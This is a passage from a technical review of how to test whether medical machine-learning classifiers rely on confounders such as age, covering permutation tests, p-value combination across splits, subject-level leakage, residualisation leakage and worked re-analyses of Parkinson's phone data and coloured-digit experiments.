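Low power in a test of R ⊥ A | Y favours the developer. If all 30 splits gave p-values near 0.03, the combined p-value, twice their median, would be about 0.06, and the developer could report no significant dependence on age. The report should therefore include the size of the association, whatever the combined p-value.

Guo and Shah's own method estimates the correct threshold from the data:

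1. Compute a test statistic on each of L random splits and average the results. The statistic must have a known distribution in large samples when the null hypothesis is true.
2. Draw many smaller samples from the data, each with about n / log n cases. For 1,000 cases, their settings give 600 samples of 144.
3. Run the whole procedure, with L new splits, on each small sample. This gives a table with one row per sample and one column per split.
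4. Rank all the entries in the table together, and replace each with the value at the same rank in the known null distribution.
5. Average each row. Reject the null hypothesis if the average from step 1 exceeds 95% of the row averages.

Step 4 matters when the null hypothesis is false, because a real dependence would also raise the statistics in the small samples and make the threshold too high. The ranks remove this shift but preserve how splits of the same data resemble one another. In large samples, the false-positive rate approaches the nominal level instead of staying far below it.

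The method takes a lot of computation when every statistic requires training a classifier. With 30 splits, step 3 involves training 18,000 classifiers. Each would also train on only about 100 cases, and a large network trained on so few may behave quite differently from one trained on 700. The method therefore suits small, fast models. The T statistic of the Generalised Covariance Measure is convenient for these models because it meets the requirement in step 1.

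Repeating the split can still be worthwhile with the simpler rules for combining p-values. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) combines p-values over splits to test whether particular features matter to a model. It reports that combining them stabilises the result and can often make up for the power lost by splitting.

### The smallest p-value that shuffling can give

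With m shuffles, a permutation p-value can't be lower than 1/(m + 1), or about 0.001 for 1,000 shuffles. An analyst who tests all five relations on 30 splits has 150 p-values. A Bonferroni correction multiplies each by 150, so the smallest possible corrected value is about 0.15, and no test can reach 0.05 even if the classifier relies only on age.

To reach 0.05 after the correction, a p-value has to be at most 0.05/150 = 1/3,000, which requires at least 2,999 shuffles. With exactly 2,999, the test rejects only if no shuffle reaches the real statistic. If the exact p-value, from an unlimited number of shuffles, were 0.0001, at least one of the 2,999 would reach the real statistic about 26% of the time, and the test would fail to reject. With 29,999 shuffles, the test still rejects if up to nine reach it, so it is very unlikely to fail to reject.

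Changing the order of the corrections often takes less computation. The analyst can combine the 30 p-values for each relation by doubling their median, then multiply the result by 5 to correct for testing five relations. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible corrected p-value is then 0.001 × 2 × 5 = 0.01.

More shuffles don't help if the data allow only a few different arrangements. The diagnoses of four patients and four controls of the same age can be arranged in only 70 ways, so a test of R ⊥ Y | A on these eight people can't give a p-value below 1/70, or 0.014. Phipson and Smyth note that different arrangements can also give the same statistic, especially in two-sided tests with equal groups. In a two-sided test here, swapping all the patient and control labels leaves the size of the difference unchanged, which raises the minimum to 2/70, or 0.029.

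### Several recordings from one person

Phone studies often collect many recordings per person. If a random split assigns each recording separately, most people appear in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then learn to recognise individuals and reproduce their diagnoses.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, measured this effect by shuffling the diagnoses between people. All of a person's recordings received the same new label, so a classifier could still benefit from recognising the person, but not the disease. They split the recordings at random, trained a classifier on the shuffled labels and computed its AUC, repeating this 1,000 times.

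In a test on voice recordings from 11 patients and 11 controls, with at least 100 recordings per person, the AUCs after shuffling the labels centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real labels fell in the middle of the shuffled AUCs, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. All 22 people were men, and the researchers had matched patients and controls on age, so balancing the demographics had not stopped the classifier from recognising individuals. In larger groups, of up to 240 people, the shuffled AUCs were lower because individuals were harder to recognise. The researchers cite a literature review in which 28 of 62 papers with repeated measurements had split their data by recording.

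Aggul found a similar gap in EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, cut into two-second windows. For Parkinson's disease, balanced accuracy was 92% when windows from the same person could appear in both the training and test parts, and 56% when the test part contained only new people. For attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, it fell from 96% to 61%.

This leakage can also hide reliance on a confounder. If a classifier recognises everyone and has memorised their diagnoses, it gives all patients one score and all controls another. No variation remains within a diagnosis for age to explain, so a test of R ⊥ A | Y finds no dependence, while a test of R ⊥ Y | A rejects strongly. Both results look good, but the same classifier might rely mainly on age when it scores a new person.

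*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* defends splitting by recording in some cases. It argues that a split by person depends on the data, so the training and test sets may have different distributions. A model may then fit new people badly because the training set included no one like them. Chaibub Neto and colleagues accept that their models showed signs of this problem, but reply that adding more people reduces it and that it can't explain the whole gap in accuracy. A split by person also matches the intended use of a classifier meant for new patients.

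### Shuffling people instead of recordings

Splitting by person doesn't make the recordings in the test part independent. Suppose 100 people with the same diagnosis contribute 20 recordings each, and a person's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. A person's age is the same in every recording. If score and age are unrelated, the variance of their estimated correlation is larger than 2,000 independent recordings would give by a factor of

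1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 × 1 = 10.5,

where 0.5 and 1 are the within-person correlations of score and age. The 2,000 recordings are worth only about 190 independent cases, and a test that ignores this rejects a true null hypothesis about 55% of the time.

Other fields have measured errors of this size. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* found false-positive rates of about 20% to 50% when an analysis ignored differences between the people or animals measured repeatedly. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* simulated 500 series of brain measurements in which neighbouring time points were correlated. Shuffling the time points one by one gave at least one false positive in 81% of datasets, instead of the intended 5%. Shuffling them in blocks of 20 reduced this to 5.4%.

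When the confounder is a property of the person, such as age, each person is one block. To test R ⊥ A | Y, the analyst shuffles ages between people with the same diagnosis and assigns each person's new age to all of that person's recordings. Averaging each person's scores first gives the same protection and is simpler. If older people made more recordings, their averages will vary less, so using the same number of recordings from everyone is safer.

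For a confounder that changes between recordings, such as background noise, the shuffling should be within each person instead, provided the recordings are otherwise interchangeable. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends the approach to nested blocks, such as recordings within sessions within people, or siblings within families. Its method exchanges only blocks with the same size and internal structure. These restrictions control false positives but may reduce power because they leave fewer possible arrangements.

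### Scores from different cross-validation models

Cross-validation gives every case one held-out score, but each fold has its own model, and a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in two of them. Pooling the scores and testing them as if a single classifier had produced them ignores this possible difference.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) prove in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that this method, which tests each case with a model trained on all the others, can misstate a model's performance even without a confounder. With 10 patients and 10 controls, patients make up 9 of the 19 training cases (47%) when a patient is left out, and 10 of 19 (53%) when a control is left out. A model that ignores the features and always predicts the proportion of patients in its training set would therefore give every patient a lower score than every control. Its pooled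 AUC would be 0, although its true AUC is 0.5.

A similar effect can make a classifier look confounded. Suppose 80% of the people at one hospital and 20% at another are patients, and a researcher tests each hospital with a model trained on the other. Neither model was trained on both hospitals, so neither can have learned the difference between them. But the model trained where patients are rare gives lower probabilities. A person whose features are equally typical of patients and controls gets a score of 0.2 at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second. When the scores are pooled, those of people with the same diagnosis differ sharply by hospital, and a test rejects R ⊥ A | Y.

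The problem is often smaller in practice. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* reports that pooled AUCs and AUCs averaged over folds performed similarly in preliminary experiments. *A strategy to build and validate a prognostic biomarker model* found them almost equal under one way of forming the folds, but under another, where the number of events differed between folds, the AUC from pooled survival predictions was too low. Giving every fold the same share of patients therefore removes much of the difference, but does not guarantee that the scores are comparable.

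For a confounder such as age, the analyst can avoid pooling by shuffling ages within each diagnosis and fold, which gives one p-value per fold. These p-values are also dependent, because each model trains on the other folds' cases, so the analyst needs to combine them using one of the rules above.

### Adjustments that use the test cases

An adjustment's parameters, such as the slope of each feature on age, are part of the training procedure, so they should be estimated from the training part of the split. If the test features are residualised with slopes estimated from the test part, every residualised feature has a correlation of exactly zero with age in that part, and so does any linear score computed from them. A test of the correlation between score and age then can't reject, even if the adjustment would fail for new patients. With slopes from the training part, the correlation in the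 test part can differ from zero, so the test can detect a failure.

Estimating the slopes from all the data is a milder version of the same mistake. It makes little difference with one slope and 1,000 cases, but it matters more when the adjustment has many parameters. For example, if the analyst subtracts a separate mean for each of 50 imaging centres with 20 people each, a person's own scan makes up a twentieth of the mean subtracted from it.

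Adjustments that use the outcome can also reveal the test cases' diagnoses to the classifier. This happens when the method treats test patients and test controls differently, and such a method would not work for a patient whose diagnosis is unknown. Regressing each feature on age and disease together is safe if the analyst estimates the age term on the training data and uses only that term to adjust new cases.

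Matching and weighting change the sample that the result describes. Chaibub Neto and colleagues adjusted both the training and test sets in each split, so their tests show how a classifier performs on matched test cases. Its scores on the full, unmatched population may differ.

### A recommended procedure

1. Before training, set aside a test part, keeping all of a person's recordings on the same side. Write down the null hypothesis, the statistic, the significance level and the number of shuffles.
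2. Make every other decision on the remaining data. This includes fitting the adjustment, choosing the model's settings and training the classifier.
3. Score the test part once and run the planned test once, shuffling people rather than recordings. Report the size of the association along with the p-value.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on many random splits of the remaining data to check its stability. Report the median and range of the association, and how the p-values vary.
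5. If the repeated splits also have to provide a p-value, use a combination rule chosen in step 1, with enough shuffles to reach the significance level after every correction.

The test part is no longer held-out data once its result influences the classifier. If a developer sees a rejection of R ⊥ A | Y, then keeps changing the adjustment and retesting on the same people until p exceeds 0.05, the final result is a favourable one chosen from several. A new adjustment needs new test cases, or at least a report of every attempt.

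Step 1 may be impractical with a small dataset. Setting aside 30% of 300 people leaves only 90 for testing, and in Spisak's simulations, tests on about that many people often missed weak confounding. Repeated splits with a combination rule can then be the main test, although the result applies to the training procedure and not to a particular classifier. More splits reduce the effect of chance on how the data are divided, but they don't add people, and He and colleagues found that they don't remove the errors in poorly fitted regression curves.

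## Two complete checks: Parkinson's phone data and coloured digits

In 2019 Chaibub Neto and colleagues used independence tests to judge three ways of removing the effect of age from a Parkinson's classifier. In 2020 Chaibub Neto ran a similar check on a neural network trained on handwritten digits with misleading colours. Both analyses demonstrate a method, and their results don't show what classifiers can do now. Each has a weak step that an analyst could avoid today.

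### Design of the Parkinson's analysis

Chaibub Neto and colleagues used data from 3,944 participants in the phone study, 796 with Parkinson's and 3,148 without. A deep neural network had extracted 50 features from the raw accelerometer recordings. The network came from the team that won a public competition, run by Sieberts and colleagues, to find useful features in those recordings.

The classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature is above 0.3. Each forest had 500 trees, and each question could use one of 7 randomly chosen features.

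The researchers split the data at random 30 times. In each split they trained one forest without adjustment and three after adjusting the training and test parts for age, using matching for one, approximate inverse probability weighting for another and residualisation for the third. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, describe the approximate weighting as oversampling people according to their weights, so a person with a large weight appears several times.

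They then tested the five relations among R, A and Y with rank correlations. When a result suggested independence, they also ran a distance correlation test.

| Adjustment | Independence they expected | Independence they found | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Confounded |
| Matching | A ⊥ Y | A ⊥ Y, in both kinds of test | Passed |
| Weighting | A ⊥ Y | A ⊥ Y in a few splits by rank correlation, in none by distance correlation | Failed |
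| Residualisation | R ⊥ A \| Y | None | Failed |

Matching passed the test but excluded many participants. If each patient had one matched control, at most 1,592 of the 3,944 people remained. The pass is unsurprising because matching equalises the ages directly. Here the test mainly catches mistakes, such as matching within age bands that are too broad.

### Why weighting failed

After weighting, the distance correlation test of A ⊥ Y gave p = 0.001 in all 30 splits, about the lowest value possible with 1,000 shuffles. Plots of the ages also showed that weighting improved the balance but did not fully remove the association.

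The likely cause is the model used to compute the weights. In their earlier analysis of the phone data, Chaibub Neto and colleagues estimated each person's probability of disease with a logistic regression, but suspected the true relation did not follow the logistic form.

A small error in that model can have a large effect. The third section's example of a rare disease of old age had three age groups of 200 people, in which 5%, 5% and 65% were patients. Each of the ten patients in the youngest group should have a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so that together they stand for 200 people. But a logistic regression on the group number estimates their probability of disease at about 1.3%, so each gets a weight of about 79 and together they stand for nearly 800 people. In the weighted sample, 73% of patients but 33% of controls are in the youngest group, so the patients are now too young compared with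 the controls.

The p-values of 0.001 probably overstate the evidence, because copies of one person are not independent cases. If every test case appeared twice, a rank correlation test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 17% of the time. The age plots don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

### How residualisation revealed age

The AUC was higher with residualisation than without adjustment, so the method at first seemed to work very well. To find out why, Chaibub Neto and colleagues compared how much the forests relied on each feature before and after residualisation. The four least important features had become the four most important, and they were also the four with the strongest nonlinear association with age.

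The most extreme was Feature23, which had only two values. If the regression line for such a feature is a + b × age, the residual is −a − b × age for everyone whose feature was 0 and 1 − a − b × age for everyone whose feature was 1. People who had the same value before residualisation now have residuals that depend on their exact age.

An invented example with ten people shows the effect. Only one person, aged 70, has a feature value of 1, and everyone aged 60 or over is a patient. The regression line is 0.1 + 0.01 × (age − 50).

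| Age | People | Diagnosis | Feature | Regression line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | Control | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 2 | Control | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 2 | Control | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 60 | 2 | Patient | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 70 | 1 | Patient | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 70 | 1 | Patient | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The original feature identifies only one of the four patients, and its AUC is 0.625. With the residuals, a tree needs only two splits to classify all ten people correctly, for an AUC of 1. It labels everyone below −0.15 or above 0.4 as a patient. The residuals contain no new information about disease, so the whole improvement comes from age.

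The feature's Pearson correlation with age falls from 0.47 to exactly 0, because the one large residual at age 70 offsets the downward trend in the others. But the squared distance correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.49. A linear classifier could not use this dependence, because any weighted sum of residualised features is also uncorrelated with age in the data used for the regression.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues showed in *Confound-leakage* (2023) that the problem is general. In one experiment, they used two yes-or-no features from a heart disease dataset and treated the outcome itself as the confounder, so residualisation should have left nothing to learn. Before residualisation, a decision tree had 117 nodes and an AUC of 0.74. Afterwards, a tree with 5 nodes reached 0.99, because each feature now had four slightly different values instead of two, one for each combination of original value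 and outcome.

Hamdan and colleagues also found the leak with rounded numbers and skewed distributions, so it doesn't require two-valued features. It grew with the number of features. They tried to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in a dataset of 126 people with 6,016 speech features. Residualising on age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.71 to 0.86.

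To check whether this improvement was real, they shuffled each feature across people to destroy its link with the diagnosis, then residualised. With the depression score as the only confounder, the AUC on these meaningless features was 0.84. Anyone who combines residualisation with a nonlinear classifier can run the same check. An AUC well above 0.5 is a strong warning of a leak, but an AUC near 0.5 does not rule one out. In one of their simulations, the leak showed up only when they shuffled features within each value of the confounder instead of across the whole sample.

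A rise in performance after adjustment is a reason to run this check, although adjustment can also raise performance legitimately by removing noise. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a small rise after removing sex, age and education, and attributes it to the same leak.

### The wrong expected pattern

Chaibub Neto and colleagues expected successful residualisation to produce R ⊥ A | Y, so they counted a rejection of that independence as a failure. But Chaibub Neto later showed that linear residualisation creates a dependence on age among people with the same diagnosis (see the second section). The test could therefore have rejected R ⊥ A | Y even without a leak.

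Other evidence showed that the verdict was still right. The scores were correlated with age overall, which linear residualisation should prevent in a linear classifier. But a forest can produce such a correlation in other ways, so the rise in AUC and the analysis of Feature23 together are stronger evidence.

The sign of the partial correlation between score and age would also have helped. Among people with the same diagnosis, older people score lower if residualisation removes too much, and higher if age leaks into a classifier trained on mostly older patients. Rao and colleagues saw the first effect in brain scans. When they adjusted the images for the confounder, the prediction errors shifted against the bias in the training sample, while the errors of all their other models shifted with it.

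### What to change in the Parkinson's analysis

The weakest step was extracting the 50 features before the tests. The network that did this had been trained on the diagnoses of the same 3,944 people. Splitting these people at random afterwards kept the forest from training on the test cases, but the features could already contain information about those cases' diagnoses.

Like the leakage between recordings in the previous section, this can inflate the AUC, make R ⊥ Y | A too easy to reject, and hide a dependence of R on A given Y. It doesn't affect the conclusions about matching and weighting, because those depend on A ⊥ Y, which doesn't involve the features.

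The features do seem to contain real information about the disease. In the competition, Sieberts and colleagues scored them on people whose diagnoses they had withheld from the teams. The best submission had an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.627 for a model that used only age and gender. But the test set was small, and only 2 of the 36 submissions were significantly better than the age-and-gender model.

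A new analysis should train the feature network again within each split, or run all the tests on people whose diagnoses the network never used. It should also make these changes:

- Test R ⊥ A | Y by shuffling ages within each diagnosis.
- Test R ⊥ Y | A by exchanging diagnoses between people of nearly the same age.
- Keep copies of one person together when shuffling a resampled dataset.
- Choose a rule for combining the p-values from the 30 splits in advance.

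### Digits with misleading colours

*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* describes an experiment in which Chaibub Neto controlled the confounder. The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Digits 0 to 4 had the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 had the label 1. In the training images, 98% of digits labelled 1 were red and 98% of those labelled 0 were green.

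Here Y is the label, A is the colour, and R is the predicted probability of label 1. In the six test sets, 98%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of images, respectively, had the usual colour for their label. A classifier that detected only colour would be 98% accurate on the first set and 10% accurate on the last. Chaibub Neto repeated the experiment 100 times with new random colourings.

Strictly speaking, colour is a mediator in this experiment rather than a confounder, because the label determined the probability of each colour. A mediator is a variable on a causal path, here from the label to the image. The correction and the expected result are the same as for a confounder. If the correction works, the score is related to colour only through the label, so R ⊥ A | Y should hold.

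### Correcting the learned features

The correction is the alternative to residualisation from the second section. It comes from Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, which developed it for linear models. To apply it to a neural network:

1. Train the network on the coloured images. For each image, record the 16 values that the network computes in its last layer before the output. These are the features X.
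2. For each feature, fit a regression on the training images: X = constant + β × label + θ × colour + residual.
3. Subtract θ × colour from the feature in both the training and test images.
4. Train a logistic regression on the corrected training features, and use it to score the corrected test features.

The analyst needs to know the colour of each test image but not its label. They also don't need to know how the 16 features affect one another, because in a linear model the residuals can absorb those relations. The network doesn't need retraining.

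Chaibub Neto argues for a linear correction on the grounds that the network's output layer is itself a logistic regression on the 16 features, so an accurate network's features must suit a linear rule for predicting the label. This is a good argument about the label, but it doesn't show that colour has the same effect on a feature for both labels, which step 3 assumes.

### Accuracy and partial correlations

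The uncorrected classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the colours in the test images became less like those in training, while the corrected classifier's accuracy remained high on all six test sets. The uncorrected classifier was more accurate when 98% or 90% of the test images had the usual colour, because colour was still a useful clue.

Chaibub Neto also tried balancing the training data by discarding images with common combinations of label and colour and adding 24 rotated copies of each image with a rare combination. Each combination then made up a quarter of the images. Balancing helped, but the network still lost considerably more accuracy than the corrected classifier when the colours changed most.

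The check on R ⊥ A | Y used the partial correlation between score and colour given the label. These correlations were close to zero in all six test sets with the correction and far from zero without it.

### Why this check could hardly fail

Chaibub Neto checked only linear partial correlations. This is the weak step, because the correction itself sets almost the same quantity to zero. Curvature is not a problem here, since colour and label each have only two values.

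Suppose a feature averages 1 for label 0 in either colour, but for label 1 it averages 2 when the digit is green and 4 when it is red. Turning a digit from green to red therefore adds 0 for label 0 and 2 for label 1. The regression in step 2 fits a single colour effect for both labels, which is the average, 1. Step 3 then subtracts 1 from the feature's value in every red image.

| Label | Colour | Average before correction | Average after correction |
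|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Red | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Green | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Red | 4 | 3 |

After the correction, red lowers the feature by 1 for label 0 and raises it by 1 for label 1. These effects cancel, so the partial correlation with colour is zero even though the feature depends on colour for both labels. The same cancellation occurs in all six test sets, because the share of images with the usual colour is the same for both labels. It may not be exact for R, because the final score is a nonlinear function of the features. Even so, a partial correlation near zero is only weak evidence that the correction worked.

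The accuracy results are better evidence. If each feature value in the example also had normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier used a cut-off of 2, it would be about 84% accurate when every digit had its usual colour but only 74% accurate when every colour was reversed. A large remaining effect of this kind should therefore have reduced accuracy in the later test sets, where the corrected classifier still performed well.

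The fifth section's distance covariance test within each class is a better choice, because opposite effects can't cancel. It would have the least power in the first test set, where only about 200 of the 10,000 images have the unusual colour for their label. For a weak effect, the test has about as much power on that set as it would on 784 images with evenly divided colours.

### The same correction on the phone data

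Chaibub Neto and colleagues also tried the correction on the Parkinson's data in 2020, using features from the deep learning team that came second in the competition. They divided age into three groups and set aside 900 people in whom the original association between age and disease was reversed. They trained on 2,933 others, then tested on those 900 and on another 901 people with the original association. They repeated this for 100 splits.

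Performance on the reversed test set dropped considerably less with the correction than with matching, weighting or no adjustment. Correcting only the training features also worked less well than the full correction.

The linear model shows why correcting the training data is not enough. For standardised variables, a test feature's covariance with disease (Y) is β + θ × Cov(A, Y), where A is age, and β and θ are the direct effects of disease and age on the feature. If β is 0.4, θ is 0.5 and Cov(A, Y) changes from 0.6 to −0.6, the feature's covariance with disease falls from 0.7 to 0.1, however the classifier was trained. Subtracting θ × A from the test feature keeps the covariance at 0.4.

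The comparison somewhat favours the correction, because it was the only method that used the ages of the test cases. A clinic that records age could realistically use the correction, but it can't be used where the confounder is unknown for new patients.

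## What a result shows about reliance

A test of R ⊥ A | Y measures whether R is associated with A given Y, not whether the classifier uses A. A classifier that detects only disease can fail the test, and one that uses age directly can pass it, as the next two invented examples show.

### A false alarm from a coarse label

Suppose disease severity S and age A are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5. The doctor records only whether S is above 0, so half the people have the label "patient". The classifier detects severity perfectly and nothing else, so R = S.

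Age can be written as A = 0.5 × S + e, where e is unrelated to S and has a variance of 0.75. Among patients, S covers only the upper half of the normal curve and has a variance of 1 − 2/π = 0.363. Among patients, therefore,

- Cov(R, A) = 0.5 × 0.363 = 0.182,
- Var(A) = 0.25 × 0.363 + 0.75 = 0.841,
- the correlation is 0.182 / √(0.363 × 0.841) = 0.33.

By symmetry, the correlation among controls is also 0.33. With 200 people, a test of R ⊥ A | Y would almost always reject, even though the classifier doesn't respond to age. The more severely ill patients tend to be older, and the label doesn't record severity.

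A finer label reduces the correlation within grades only gradually. With four equally common grades of severity instead of two, it is still about 0.21. If the study recorded severity on a continuous scale, the analyst should hold that score fixed instead of the diagnosis.

The alarm is false only if it is taken as a claim about what the classifier detects. The classifier does give older patients higher scores than younger patients, so it violates equalised odds, and a clinic may care about that whatever the reason for the difference.

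### A classifier that uses age and passes

The classifier mentioned in the second section subtracts one feature from another to remove age from its score. In the simplest case, the features are X1 = Y + A and X2 = A, and the output is R = X1 − X2 = Y. Then R ⊥ A | Y holds exactly, even though one of the classifier's inputs, X2, is the person's age.

Researchers who study model explanations call a variable like X2 a suppressor, because the model uses it to cancel unwanted variation in another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same two-feature example. The weights of 1 and −1 suggest that the features are equally important, although the second carries no signal of its own. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), explanation methods don't distinguish suppressors from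 confounders.

Whether this use of age matters depends on what might change. If the clinic starts to see older people, X1 and X2 rise together and the scores stay the same. If a new phone gives X2 values that are 0.3 too high, every score falls by 0.3. Passing a test of R ⊥ A | Y does not protect against this measurement error.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

A theorem supports the criterion for changes of the first kind. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger prove that if R ⊥ A | Y holds, predictions are causally stable with respect to the measured nuisance variables. Part of their definition of causal stability concerns the spurious effect, which compares the scores patients get with the scores controls would get if they had the disease but kept their present ages.

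The two classifiers from the first section illustrate this. The age-only classifier gives a high score to 83% of older patients and 17% of younger ones. Since 80% of patients are older, 70% of patients get a high score. Only 20% of controls are older, so if they had the disease, 0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 17% = 30% of them would get a high score. The spurious effect is therefore 30% − 70% = −40 percentage points. The age-blind classifier gives a high score to 70% of patients in either age group, so its spurious effect is zero.

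The general proof follows the same steps. The spurious effect is

sum over ages a of P(high score | patient, a) × [P(a | control) − P(a | patient)].

If R ⊥ A | Y holds, the first factor is the same at every age and can be moved outside the sum. The two sets of age probabilities each add up to 1, so the difference is zero. A similar argument applies to nuisance variables that the outcome affects, such as the colours in the digit experiment.

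The theorem assumes that the outcome causes the features, not the reverse. It requires overlap, meaning that every value of the nuisance variable occurs with every outcome, however rarely. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable creates another path between outcome and features. The coarse-label example violates the last assumption because unrecorded severity determines both the label and the features.

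The theorem assumes exact independence, which no test can establish. It also does not apply to classifiers that violate this condition, so rejecting independence does not prove that a classifier is unstable.

Kavak and colleagues checked stability on synthetic images, where they could redraw a shape in a new position and keep everything else the same. Networks had to tell large shapes from small ones, with horizontal and vertical position as nuisance variables. Moving the shapes changed an ordinary network's predictions considerably but barely affected a network trained with a penalty on conditional dependence for both positions. When the penalty covered only horizontal position, sensitivity to both positions fell substantially, but some remained. The experiment is good evidence for the penalty but weaker evidence for the test, because it compared training methods rather than networks that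 had passed or failed a test.

Stability also doesn't show that a model predicts well. In the experiment on predicting vertical position described earlier, two kernel-based penalties made networks nearly as stable as the sDISCO penalty did, with an average change of 0.064 compared with 0.058 for sDISCO. But when the researchers moved the shapes vertically, the R² of the predictions was about 0.60 for the kernel-based penalties and 0.72 for sDISCO.

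### Groups and individuals

The theorem concerns the distribution of scores, which can be the same at every age even if age affects individual patients' scores. Suppose 70% of patients get a high score in both the older and the younger group. Age might make no difference to anyone's score. Or 40% of patients might get a high score at any age, 30% only if they were older, and 30% only if they were younger. The rate would still be 70% in both groups, but a change of age would reverse the result for 60% of patients. The data can't distinguish the two cases, because each patient is observed at only one age.

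In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that if changing a variable would leave every individual prediction the same, certain conditional independences must hold. They also prove that no set of conditional independences limits how many individual predictions would change. A test of R ⊥ A | Y can therefore support a claim about how a clinic's patients will score as a group, but not a claim that a particular patient would have had the same score at another age.

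### Decorrelating is different from controlling

A paper from August 2026 raises another objection. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that making predictions uncorrelated with a covariate is not the same as controlling for it. They start from a model in which features and covariate contribute separately to the expected outcome:

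E[Y | X, A] = constant + f(X) + h(A).

The direct effect f(X) is what the features contribute when age is held fixed. A network trained on X alone learns f(X) + E[h(A) | X]. The second term is omitted variable bias, the part of age's contribution, h(A), that the features predict.

Their proposition concerns any centred prediction g whose average is the same at every age. Such a prediction is always at least as close to the *residual effect*, f(X) − E[f(X) | A], as to the direct effect, and the two mean squared distances differ by exactly the average of E[f(X) | A]². Decorrelation therefore targets the residual effect, which omits the part of the direct effect that age can predict. If ageing changes the brain and those changes raise the risk of a disease, the omitted part is useful information.

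In an invented linear example, X and A are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome is 2X + 3A plus noise.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | 2X |
| Prediction learned from X alone | 3.5X |
| The same prediction after regressing out age | 3.5X − 1.75A |
| Residual effect | 2X − A |

Regressing out age makes the prediction uncorrelated with age, but the prediction is still 1.75 times the residual effect, so some of the omitted variable bias remains. Training with a decorrelation penalty avoids that bias, but here any non-constant function of X contains some information about age, so the network could satisfy the penalty only by giving everyone the same score.

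The researchers also tested this on brain scans from the UK Biobank. They resampled the data so that heavy drinking depended on sex, the signal, and age, the confounder. On test data balanced for age, an ordinary network had an AUC of about 0.70 after training on balanced data and 0.62 after training on confounded data. Refitting the network's last layer with age as an extra variable reversed most of this drop in AUC, provided the refit used different data from the rest of the training. Methods that removed age from the predictions or features after training reversed only a small part of it.

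The proposition is about overall decorrelation, which is closer to R ⊥ A than to R ⊥ A | Y, so it doesn't contradict the stability theorem. But the two goals still conflict. In the linear example, a score of 2X controls for age correctly. If the noise has a variance of 1, that score's partial correlation with age given the outcome is −0.72, and a test of R ⊥ A | Y would reject even in a small sample. A researcher who wants to know what brain scans contribute to risk beyond age should include age in the model and shouldn't use this test to judge the result.

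### Significance, size and a tolerated maximum

A p-value reflects both the strength of a dependence and the number of people in the study. The table shows two invented studies that report a partial correlation between score and age given the diagnosis.

| People | Partial correlation | p | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.014 to 0.046 |
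| 50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.09 to 0.46 | −0.04 to 0.42 |

The first study detects a dependence that is probably too weak to matter. The second detects none, but its data are compatible with a strong dependence. A reader who compared only the p-values would think the first classifier relies more on the confounder.

To compute the interval for a partial correlation r with one variable held fixed:

1. Transform it to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].
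2. Add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 4), or 1.645 / √(n − 4) for a 90% interval.
3. Transform both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1).

The formula assumes roughly normal data, and the interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider. If the groups differ in spread, or people contributed several recordings each, it is safer to resample people with replacement within each diagnosis and take the interval from the resampled correlations.

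Anyone who claims that the dependence is negligible has to test that claim directly. As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, no test can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can reject effects large enough to matter. The analyst chooses the largest correlation to tolerate in either direction, such as 0.1, and tests two null hypotheses, one that the correlation is at least 0.1 and the other that it is at most −0.1. If both one-sided tests reject at the 5% level, the analyst can conclude that the correlation is within the tolerated range. Equivalently, the analyst can check that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. The study of 10,000 people passes this test even though its correlation differs significantly from zero, while the study of 50 does not pass.

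An equivalence test needs a large sample. With fewer than 273 people, the 90% interval is too wide to fit between −0.1 and 0.1 even if the observed correlation is exactly zero. To pass 80% of the time when the true correlation is zero, a study needs about 850 people. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports that the two-test method does not reject at its nominal rate when samples and tolerated values are small. A study that fails this test may only have had too few people, so its report should also give the interval.

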